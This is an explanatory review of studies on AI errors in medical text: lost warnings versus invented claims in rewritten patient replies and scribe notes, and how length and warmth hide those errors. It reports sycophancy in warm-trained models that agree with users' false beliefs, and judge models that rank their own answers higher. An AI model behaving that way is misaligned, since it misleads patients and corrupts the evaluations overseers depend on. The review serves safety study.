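Neither failure is clearly more dangerous. In a large study of clinical notes, an invented statement was more likely to be serious than a missing one, but the notes had more than three times as many serious omissions as serious inventions. Nobody appears to have compared the harm from each in rewritten replies to patients, so the evidence comes from notes, summaries and advice that models write themselves.

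### Why both matter

Both failures are worth preventing because patients act on the text they receive, even if they don't follow all of its advice. The man recovering from prostate surgery sees only the edited reply, so he can't follow an instruction from the doctor that the edit left out.

A missing fact can keep a patient from acting when he needs to. If the model leaves out the instruction to call if he can't pass urine, he may wait until morning with a blocked bladder. He may also do the wrong thing because of an added claim. If the model writes "rest in bed as much as you can", he may stop walking, which raises the risk of blood clots in his legs.

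Either failure can stop a needed action or prompt a harmful one. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI scribe's note on a patient with chest pain whose answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. The scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could keep the patient from getting the aspirin that doctors give for a suspected heart attack. Another note recorded an unbooked heart tracing as done, so a colleague who read the note might not book it. A rewrite that drops "once you stop the strong painkillers" from advice about driving can lead a drowsy patient to drive.

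The argument is also sound only if preventing one failure doesn't prevent the other. When Luo and colleagues asked Gemini for more empathy, it added many more unsupported claims but lost no more of the doctors' facts. The reverse also happens, as the experiments with prompts for clinical notes described below show. A clinic that checks for only one failure can therefore still send out replies with the other, such as a missing warning or invented advice.

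Some losses are less serious because the patient can ask about what is missing. A man who reads "hold off on cycling for a while" can see that this is vague and write back to ask how long.

But patients are unlikely to ask about a warning they never saw. Before he has any clots, the man has no reason to ask whether they matter. When he does see them, it may be the middle of the night, and the message he rereads doesn't mention them. A patient who knows some medicine, or remembers what the surgeon said, might notice the gap, but the patients who most need the warning are the least likely to. Asking can also remedy additions, since he could write back to check whether anyone has booked the visit in two weeks.

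### When a loss and an addition combine

The edited reply in the running example drops the instruction to call about clots and adds "A little blood in the urine is normal". Each change is risky alone, and the two together are riskier. The table shows what the man might do if he sees clots.

| What the edit does | What he has read about blood | What he might do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the warning and adds nothing | Call us if you see clots | Call |
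| Drops the warning | Nothing | Worry and call, or wait to see if it clears |
| Keeps the warning and adds the reassurance | A little blood is normal, but call about clots | Call, perhaps after some hesitation |
| Drops the warning and adds the reassurance | A little blood is normal | Take the clots for normal bleeding and stay at home |

If the edit had only dropped the warning, he might have been alarmed enough to call someone, as most people would think of doing if they saw clots in their urine. The reassurance makes him less alarmed. He would still have known from the doctor's warning where "a little blood" stops being normal if the edit had only added the reassurance.

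Clots can block the flow of urine, and apixaban makes bleeding harder to stop. The edit also dropped the instruction to call if he can't pass urine, so he has no guidance if a blockage happens. Because the edit offers a visit in two weeks, he may even wait until then to mention the problem.

Fact-recall and fact-precision miss this interaction because they count the lost warning and the added reassurance separately.

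A model can do something similar within one sentence. In a consultation that Fox and colleagues studied, the clinician named sudden weight gain as a reason to get in touch urgently. The scribe's note kept the symptom but attached it to the advice about booking a routine appointment, so a reader would think it could wait.

### Serious errors in clinical notes

The most detailed comparison of the two failures is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which 50 doctors checked, sentence by sentence, 450 notes that a model had written from consultation transcripts. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

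| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two percentages in the second row have different denominators. The hallucination rate is the share of the note's sentences that the transcript doesn't support. The omission rate is the share of the transcript's sentences that are relevant but missing from the note. On average, a transcript had 110 sentences and a note had 29.

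Across the 450 notes, there were 3.4 major omissions for every major hallucination. The percentages make hallucinations look slightly more common, since major hallucinations affected 0.65% of note sentences and major omissions affected 0.58% of transcript sentences. But the transcripts were longer than the notes, so the smaller percentage represents more errors.

A single hallucination was still much more likely to be major than a single omission. This is probably partly because a consultation contains many relevant but minor details, and leaving out any of them counted as an omission. Hallucinations were often more drastic, and about 30% reversed something in the transcript. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note covering treatment and follow-up.

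Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, but a note is more likely to contain a serious omission than a serious hallucination.

Neither figure applies directly to rewritten replies. A doctor's reply contains fewer minor details than a consultation, so losing a fact from it probably matters more often than losing a sentence from a consultation. The kind of information lost also differs. Only 10% of the major omissions concerned explanations and plans, which make up most of a reply to a patient. The rest concerned the patient's current problem, medical history or medication.

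The totals also combine good and bad ways of writing notes. The researchers, who all worked for the medical software company Tortus AI, ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, using a 2023 version of GPT-4. Two experiments that used some of the worst prompts produced 108 of the 286 major omissions. Without them, there were still about three major omissions for every major hallucination. The totals apparently include 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions.

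### Changing the prompt changes the failures separately

The same experiments give the best evidence that preventing one failure doesn't prevent the other. In one, Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 to put its notes into a fixed data format and include only information "strictly mentioned in the transcript". The 25 notes had 4 hallucinations but 61 major omissions. They then revised the prompt over several rounds, telling the model to be highly detailed, keep quantities, always record whether the patient had drug allergies and include every important negative finding, such as the absence of fever. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0, but hallucinations only fell from 4 to 3.

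The first prompt had therefore prevented most inventions without protecting the facts. Telling the model which kinds of fact to keep seems to have protected them. But the prompts also differed in other ways, including which headings they allowed, and those differences may have contributed.

In another comparison, a new prompt with a more detailed style guide produced fewer major and minor omissions than the company's original prompt, but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor. Compared with a different earlier prompt, the new prompt cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10.

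Both failures increased when the researchers had GPT-4 extract a list of short facts from each transcript and then write the note from that list. Major hallucinations rose from 4 with an ordinary structured prompt to 25, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. Fox and colleagues found that listing facts helps a model check a finished text, but here the list replaced the transcript as the source for the note. Anything the model left off the list was lost, and short facts without their context may be easier to combine wrongly.

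With 25 notes per prompt, a drop from 4 hallucinations to 3 is too small to be meaningful, and even a drop from 4 to 1 could be chance. The drop from 61 major omissions to none is too large to be chance.

### Emergency department summaries

A smaller study found the opposite pattern for individual errors. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 summarize doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47% omitted relevant information, 42% contained a hallucination and 10% contained an inaccuracy, meaning the summary changed something the note had stated correctly. These are 2023 models, and newer ones probably do better.

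An emergency physician then scored the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death).

| Error | Number | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10 | 0.70 |
| Omission | 64 | 0.67 |
| Hallucination | 48 | 0.42 |

Most errors were close to harmless. Omissions were more numerous than hallucinations and more harmful on average, so they accounted for about twice as much potential harm in total. Inaccuracies had the highest average harm. That would make sense if an altered fact combines the harm of an omission and a hallucination, but ten inaccuracies are too few to show that they are generally more harmful.

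Hallucinations may have scored low because of the kinds of details GPT-4 invented. In 15 cases it filled in words that the researchers had removed from the notes to protect patients' privacy, which wouldn't happen with a doctor's reply. Many of the others were follow-up instructions or advice about when to return. Williams and colleagues say these were often appropriate for the patient, though the doctor hadn't written them.

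The average also obscures the most dangerous error, a hallucination that scored 6. GPT-4 filled a removed passage with a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. Two omissions scored 4, for potential permanent harm. One summary didn't mention that staff had triggered the hospital's emergency response for a suspected stroke, and the other left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye.

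An average score for each type of error is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a particular patient. Only one physician gave the scores, after the main analysis, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.42 is suggestive at best.

### Why AI scribe studies disagree

Results from recent studies of AI scribes differ even on which failure is more common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in earlier human reviews, but only 23.1% in *One note in three*, behind wrong statements (33.5%) and additions (29.3%).

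Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded, simulated or invented consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Models searched the notes for possible errors. Two other models from different companies then tried to refute each suspected error, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes.

The low share of omissions mostly results from this strict review. The reviewing models accepted 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can confirm a fabrication by checking that the claim isn't in the transcript. To confirm an omission, it also has to decide that the missing fact belonged in the note, and a reviewer instructed to refute whatever it can will usually find a reason why it didn't. If the models had accepted suspected omissions as often as suspected fabrications, omissions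 would have been the largest group.

The reviewers also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. This was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejections that the researchers examined. The rule is reasonable for a long note, but a doctor checking the medication list may miss an allergy that the scribe put under family history.

To measure the effect of the standard, the researchers took a fifth of the notes and had one of the models review the suspected errors again under a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The model accepted 79.0% of the suspected errors, up from 9.3%, and 96.5% of the notes had at least one error, compared with 27.8% under the full strict review. Neither figure is the true rate, so a hospital that reads "one note in three" or "omissions are 23% of errors" needs to know what the reviewers counted as an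 error.

The studies' results are closer when we compare the share of notes with errors instead of the number of errors. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. In a pilot reported by Medical Economics (2026), physicians reviewed 356 notes that a scribe had written for them and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. The similar omission rates may be a coincidence, since the methods were so different. In the pilot, 94.7% of the notes had no significant errors, so most of the errors the physicians found were minor.

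The scribe study doesn't show which failure is worse, but one of its results fits the pattern in Asgari and colleagues' notes. The strict reviewers rated 26.5% of suspected omissions as highly important, compared with 34.1% of all suspected errors, so they gave omissions that rating somewhat less often than other kinds of error.

### When models give the advice

Omissions are more clearly the main problem when models give medical advice themselves. This advice is judged against what experts would recommend, not against what a particular doctor wrote. It can also contain errors of commission, where it recommends a wrong action.

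Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 cases based on questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. Physicians rated the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

In the mid-2026 version, the researchers tested 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error with the potential for severe harm. More than 80% of these severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing, and so could only make errors of omission. Its advice had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system did better than this, but the weakest system's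 rate was closer to the imaginary adviser's than to the best system's.

The 80% figure partly reflects how the test works. A system can err by omitting any one of the actions the experts wanted, but it makes an error of commission only if it recommends something harmful. The model that graded the answers also often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor could fill in some of these gaps. A patient usually couldn't, so this strict standard seems more appropriate for a message to a patient than for advice to a doctor.

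People leave things out as well. In a randomized trial, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases, some with access to GPT-5.4 and some without AI. Access improved their plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had just given them. If they had included all its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's own advice. Some of these omissions may have been deliberate, for example because a physician thought a test unnecessary.

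An answer can give plenty of advice and still fail at the most important part, as an early study of messages to patients shows. In 2023, Chen, Guevara and colleagues had GPT-4 draft answers to 100 simulated questions from cancer patients (*The effect of using a large language model to respond*, 2024). Six cancer doctors assessed the drafts. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), they saw a risk of severe harm if the draft was sent unedited, and in one assessment they saw a risk of death.

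Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to make the urgency clear. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts gave more education and self-care advice but were less likely to tell the patient to come in. Chen and colleagues don't separate missing instructions from wrong ones here, which would be hard to do. If a patient needs to go to hospital tonight, a draft that advises rest and fluids instead gives the wrong instruction and also leaves out the right one.

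### Giving serious facts more weight

Ordinary fact recall counts every fact equally, while severity weighting gives each fact a weight based on how much harm its loss could do. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the edit keeps, divided by the total weight of all the facts in the doctor's reply.

Suppose the ibuprofen, clot and urine facts in the running example each have a weight of 3 and the others each have a weight of 1, for a total of 12. The table compares the edited reply with another edit that keeps only the three serious facts.

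| Fact in the doctor's reply | Weight | Edited reply | Edit with only the serious facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| He can walk now | 1 | Kept | Lost |
| He should not cycle for now | 1 | Kept | Lost |
| The cycling ban lasts six weeks | 1 | Lost | Lost |
| No ibuprofen while on apixaban | 3 | Kept | Kept |
| Call if there are clots in the urine | 3 | Lost | Kept |
| Call if he cannot pass urine | 3 | Lost | Kept |
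| **Ordinary recall** | | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |
| **Weighted recall** | | 5 ÷ 12 = 0.42 | 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 |

Both edits lose half of the facts, so ordinary recall is 0.5 for each. Weighted recall is 0.42 for the edited reply and 0.75 for the other, which is the safer message even though it doesn't mention walking or cycling.

Precision can have weights too. If "a little blood in the urine is normal" has a weight of 3 and the saddle and the visit have 1 each, the facts in the edited reply add up to 10, of which 5 are grounded. Weighted precision is therefore 0.50. This is the same as without weights, because the correct warning about ibuprofen offsets the dangerous reassurance. The weights still show which addition to remove first. Cutting the sentence about blood would raise weighted precision to 0.71, compared with 0.56 for cutting the saddle.

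The result depends heavily on the weights. Wu and colleagues use 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. If the three serious facts had a weight of 24 and the others 1, weighted recall would be 0.35 for the edited reply and 0.96 for the edit with only the serious facts. The researchers tried many combinations of weights and chose the lowest at which the ranking of the models stayed stable, rather than estimating how much worse a severe injury is than a mild one. That is a sensible way to rank models, but a clinic can't use these weights to work out how many lost details are as bad as one lost warning.

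Their scoring also gives half credit for a partly correct action, such as the right drug at a different dose. This would be too generous for a reply to a patient, because a wrong dose can do more harm than no dose.

Someone also has to judge how serious each fact is. To check the severity scale that Fox and colleagues used, a physician graded 20 facts. The physician's grades matched the models' on 14 facts and differed by one grade on the other six. That agreement is good enough to tell a warning about clots from a minor remark, but not for fine distinctions. How serious a fact is also depends on the patient. "No ibuprofen" is vital for a man who takes apixaban and much less important for many others.

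### Why people excuse omissions

People tend to judge harm caused by action as worse than equal harm caused by inaction. Psychologists call this omission bias. If it affects people who write instructions for rewriting tools or review their output, they may guard against hallucinated additions more carefully than against lost information.

*No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes the standard experiment, by the psychologists Ritov and Baron. Participants imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that prevents the disease but kills some children through side effects. The researchers vary the vaccine's death rate from 0 to 10 in 10,000 and ask participants at which rates they would vaccinate their own child. Many refuse even when the vaccine would kill fewer children than the disease.

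One explanation is that people expect to feel more responsibility and regret for harm they cause by acting than by not acting, according to the review *Mapping the Cognitive Biases Related to Vaccination*. The effect also extends to real choices. *Nudging Immunity* cites a study in which adults who showed more omission bias in such an imaginary scenario were less likely to get a free flu vaccine.

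The evidence that people see causing harm as worse than allowing it is mixed. In interviews for *Making sense of perceptions of risk of diseases and vaccinations*, most parents, whether or not they had vaccinated their children, said they would feel worse if their child died of a disease they could have prevented than if the child died from a vaccine. People may not choose what they say they would in an interview, but the result suggests that the bias is far from universal. It also may not be a mistake. *Nudging Immunity* points out that people might still hold the preference after careful thought, and many moral traditions treat causing harm as worse than allowing it.

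None of these studies tested how people judge edited medical text. In Luo and colleagues' rewriting experiment, both the stricter prompt and the urologists' review focused on additions, which fits the idea that people judge omissions less harshly. But people may focus on additions simply because they don't notice omissions. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to point out a lost warning and an equally harmful addition to the same doctors and ask how serious each one is.

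Even someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it has little reason to excuse information loss. A doctor who forgets to mention clots has failed to warn the patient, but a rewriting tool that deletes a doctor's warning takes away a protection the patient would otherwise have had. Deleting the warning is therefore closer to causing harm than to allowing it.

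## How length and warmth hide both failures

Length and warmth in a rewrite can make it harder for doctors to notice and correct a lost warning or an invented claim. A longer reply looks more complete even when facts are missing. Readers and grading models often rate long or warm answers more highly, so a rewrite can score better while being less accurate. A friendlier tone can also change the meaning of an instruction, as when "call us at once" becomes "feel free to reach out".

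### Length and the look of completeness

The doctor in the running example wrote 27 words, and the warmer version has 58. Suppose the doctor had asked for a brief version instead and received this:

> You can walk now. No cycling for a while. No ibuprofen while on apixaban.

The brief and warm versions both omit the six weeks and the two reasons to call, which are three of the doctor's six facts. The brief version has only 14 words, about half as many as the original, so the doctor would probably suspect a cut and look for it. The warm version is twice as long as the original, so its length doesn't suggest that anything is missing. A tool that alerted the doctor whenever a rewrite was much shorter than the original would catch the brief version but miss the warm one.

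Doctors may overlook more omissions in longer rewrites, but this is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. A simple test would be to delete the same warning from a short and a long version of a reply, then count how many doctors notice the omission in each version.

Model-drafted replies to patients are generally longer than clinicians' own messages, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 35 studies of such drafts. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians rated replies without knowing who or what had written them. Among the replies they considered usable, GPT-4's drafts averaged 90.5 words and the staff's replies 65.4, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07). These models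 had no doctor's reply to follow, but the editing models in Luo and colleagues' experiment also expanded short replies.

The physicians in Small and colleagues' study seem to have found the drafts more complete than the staff replies. Among the replies they marked down for content, they called 24 of 39 staff replies incomplete, but only 11 of 33 drafts. They had no list of what each patient needed to know, so the drafts may only have looked more complete. The physicians also agreed very little with one another about content, with a score of 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

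### Longer explanations make readers more confident

There is good experimental evidence that length alone raises readers' confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had models answer exam and trivia questions, then write explanations of different lengths for the same answer. Since the answer didn't change, a longer explanation couldn't make it more likely to be right.

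In this part of the study, 179 people each saw 40 questions, each with one explanation, and estimated the chance that the model's answer was correct. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for short ones. The briefest explanations had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

People trusted answers most when they came with long explanations, less with short ones, and least with none. The results were 25 times as likely if long explanations raised confidence more than short ones as if both had the same effect.

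The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a reader had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. The figure was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions.

The same experiment shows that readers use hedges. They were much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began with "I am sure". In a simulation, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the explanations whose wording matched the model's certainty, and readers then did better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A rewrite that turns "a possible infection" into "an infection" therefore probably makes the patient surer than the doctor was.

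The participants judged answers to general questions from models that are now old. A patient reading a message from his own doctor has more at stake and more reason to trust it from the start. Length may therefore matter less to him, or he may be even less inclined to doubt a long reply.

### Patients' trust in inaccurate answers

Patients can also find a wrong medical answer convincing. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), readers couldn't tell a model's answers from doctors'. They rated even the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors'. The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. The study doesn't show whether length or warmth made the answers convincing.

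The name on the message also affects how satisfied people are with it. EMARKETER's *Consumers like messages from physicians, until they find out AI wrote them* describes a study of more than 1,400 people who preferred messages written by AI, which were longer, more detailed and more empathetic than physicians' messages. But they were more satisfied when told that a physician was the author, even if this was untrue. DHInsights' *Patients prefer AI-written messages … until they learn "who" wrote them* (2025) reports the same pattern from research at Stanford and Duke. An edited reply has the model's style and goes out under the doctor's name, so it has both advantages.

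The best-known comparison of doctors and a model, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), shows how hard it is to separate the effects of length and kindness. ChatGPT answered 195 questions from a medical forum on Reddit, and health professionals compared its answers with ones that physicians had posted. They preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

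Ayers and colleagues compared answers from the 2022 version of ChatGPT with answers from physicians volunteering on a forum. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. A longer answer has more room for sympathy and can look as if more effort went into it. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy, although the study is often cited as evidence that models are kinder than doctors. The evaluators also didn't check separately for accuracy or invented information.

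*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a more recent study of diabetes counseling, has the same weakness. Raters gave the model's answers an average of 4.37 for quality and the clinicians' answers 3.58. The two sets differed markedly in length, so it's unclear how much of the preference was for better content.

### Length bias in automatic judges

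A hospital that can't have people read thousands of rewrites may use a judge model instead. If the judge favors long answers, the hospital could end up choosing the tool that adds the most.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers. The models tended to rank an answer 1.31 positions higher than one half its length. This figure comes from comparing how the same model ranked answers to the same question, after adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. In simulated consultations, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.66 to 3.00 positions.

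These are associations, and some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank. The judges had to score completeness as one of five qualities, so the instructions gave longer answers an advantage. Ansari and colleagues haven't yet completed a physician review of the answers, which would help show how much of the preference was justified.

On average, each judge also ranked its own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. So if a vendor uses the same model to rewrite replies and grade them, the grades may be too high even when the rewrites aren't longer than the originals.

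*The Unreliable Judges* gives stronger evidence that judges reward length itself. It compared six AI judges with 71 human experts. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that each appeared beside the wrong question, only the long ones kept their high scores. By directly altering the judges' internal workings, the researchers found that wordiness was a major cause of the judges' preference for AI-written answers. The human experts' scores didn't rise with length.

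People can also favor longer answers, though. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue outside medicine, human raters had a length bias of 12.9%, compared with 17.3% for AI judges. Subject experts may be less swayed by extra words, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests padding and useful length separately. When judges compared an answer with a longer version that was no better, three of the judges preferred the padded version, while Claude slightly preferred the original. When those four judges compared a complete answer with one that had been cut short, they picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. A judge can therefore recognize an obviously unfinished answer and still reward padding. That ability may not help with a warm rewrite that drops one warning, because the rewrite doesn't look unfinished.

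Other studies have found little or no length bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers to general questions. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a judge in both this study and Ansari and colleagues', so differences in task or measurement probably explain part of the disagreement. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites another general test, in which judges worked from criteria written for each question and showed no length bias.

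Specific criteria don't always solve the problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI's HealthBench tests use such criteria to grade answers about health, and a newer version, HealthBench Professional, introduced a correction for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the formula:

- adjusted score = original score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

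Here c is a small constant that differs between tests. For HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult questions, the correction subtracts about 0.8 points out of 100 for every 100 characters beyond 2,000. The table shows two models' scores before the correction, calculated from the average lengths and adjusted scores in the report.

| Model | Average length | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
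| KMed-31B | 4,100 characters | about 42 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,700 characters | about 39 | 41 |

KMed-31B appears slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol before the length correction, but GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead after it. The size of that gap depends largely on the choice of c, so the corrected scores aren't the true ones either. Still, the reversal shows how much length can affect a ranking.

Correcting for length still doesn't reveal a dangerous sentence. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also adjusts for length, but it first gives a score of zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, so many correct points can't make up for one serious mistake. A hospital could apply the same rule to rewrites, giving a zero to any that lost a warning about clots, however kind or detailed.

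### When a friendlier tone changes the instruction

Length and high ratings hide errors that are already in a text. Rewriting an instruction to sound warmer can also create an error, because many of the words that make it sound stern are part of its meaning. These examples are invented.

| The doctor writes | The model returns | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Call us at once if you cannot pass urine. | Feel free to reach out if you have any trouble passing urine. | The urgency is gone, and an order has become an offer |
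| Do not drive this week. | It might be nice to let someone else drive this week. | A ban has become a suggestion |
| This needs a scan before you travel. | We'd love to get you scanned, and I hope you enjoy your trip! | The scan no longer has to come first |

Each warm sentence keeps the doctor's topic, so it would pass a quick check that the subject of each instruction is still there. To catch a change in strength, the reviewer has to compare the original and rewritten instructions, which takes more attention and is easy to skip when the new sentence sounds like something a considerate doctor would write.

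Politeness may explain why models do this. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) point out in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that people often soften hard truths and avoid contradicting others to protect a relationship. Models learn from human writing, so asking them to be warm may also bring out these habits.

The website summary of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives a medical example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models say this is a hoax. A model trained to be warm might start by calling coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack. A reader could take that as encouragement to cough instead of calling an ambulance.

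The evidence on urgency in messages to patients comes from studies of AI drafting rather than rewriting. Some of the physicians in Small and colleagues' study complained that GPT-4's drafts were insensitive to how urgent a problem was, and most of the harmful drafts in Chen and colleagues' cancer study had the same fault. Neither study shows that warmth was the cause. Nobody appears to have tested whether patients wait longer to call after reading "feel free to reach out" than after reading "call us at once". That seems likely, since the first phrase lets them decide whether to call.

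### Models trained to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the largest experiment on whether warmth reduces accuracy. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be warmer while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewrites, including GPT-4o and models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions.

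The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and by an average of 7.4 points across all four. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any one set. That range apparently describes harder conditions, such as questions that include a false belief.

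The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the question expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree. Patient portal messages contain both. A frightened man might write, "I think the bleeding is just from walking, is that right?" If the editing model is given his question as well as the doctor's reply, it could add reassurance the doctor never gave. This is an inference from models that were answering questions, not editing.

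Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models' responses averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the originals, so padding can't have caused the errors. After the researchers corrected for length, warmth was still associated with a 7.0-point rise in errors. Nearly all the warm models did as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and they did about as well as the originals or better.

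One weakness is that the models were trained on warm rewrites, and the researchers compared only 50 of them with the originals. If GPT-4o had softened some corrections or dropped some conditions in the rewrites, the models would have learned to do the same. That would make the result more relevant to rewriting tools, but the models would have learned from slightly inaccurate examples as well as from a warm tone.

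Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the extra training caused most of the decline. They rebuilt a larger set of conversations from the same source, then trained copies of three small models on the original responses and other copies on warm rewrites of them. The table shows the change in MedQA accuracy, in percentage points.

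| Model | Trained on unchanged responses | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −10 | −9 |

Warmth made almost no difference when Shi and colleagues trained the models on material closer to the test questions. Even the warm versions stayed within 2 points of their original MedQA scores.

This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't overturn it. Training on unchanged responses also lowered two models' mathematics scores, by 14 and 27 points, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models scored about the same as before. Shi and colleagues' training therefore seems to have caused more general damage, which could have hidden a smaller effect of warmth. Shi and colleagues also used only small models, and they don't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold versions kept their accuracy.

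The earlier version's title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, stated the effect as a general rule. The published title says only that such training "can" reduce accuracy, which fits the evidence better.

### Training a model and instructing one

Both experiments mainly trained models, which changes how they respond to everything, while a rewriting tool only instructs a model for one task without changing it. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested instructions by telling three of the original models to be warm. Accuracy sometimes fell, by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief, but the effects were generally smaller and less consistent than after training.

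Shi and colleagues found that the effect of an instruction varies greatly. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to be warm in every situation cut its score on a medical reasoning test from 43% to 22%. The same instruction raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt also led it to reason more carefully. A hospital can't assume that an instruction that works for one model or task will be safe for another.

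The patient's tone can also affect the answer. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical questions, accuracy fell in five of the six model versions they tested. Llama sometimes suggested crisis support instead of answering an upset patient's medical question.

Rewriting is easier than any of these tasks because the doctor has already supplied the answer. The most relevant evidence is therefore an experiment on rewriting itself, in which Luo and colleagues changed only how strongly the instruction asked for empathy. When asked for more empathy, Gemini, the only model tested, added more unsupported claims but lost no more of the doctors' facts.

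### What warmth and length can add

Curt replies have drawbacks too. Physicians in Small and colleagues' study marked down 40 staff replies and 27 drafts for style, citing an inappropriate tone in 18 of the staff replies and 3 of the drafts. In some comments, they called the staff's replies unresponsive or even rude. A patient who feels brushed off may not write again when something goes wrong, although the study didn't follow patients to find out.

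Howick, Moscrop and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations*, combined 28 randomized trials and found that empathic or positive communication from clinicians slightly improved outcomes such as pain and anxiety. The trials tested clinicians, so a model's friendly sentences may not have the same effect. But the result is a good reason to want warmer replies, as long as they keep their medical content.

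Some extra length is useful. A few words on what apixaban does can help a patient understand why he should avoid ibuprofen. *MDIA* (2026) tested a diagnostic system on 525 HealthBench Professional cases. Answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47, because they left out needed content. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68. When the developers told the system to cut filler but keep doses, time limits and warning signs, the average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the score rose. Part of that rise probably came from a smaller length penalty.

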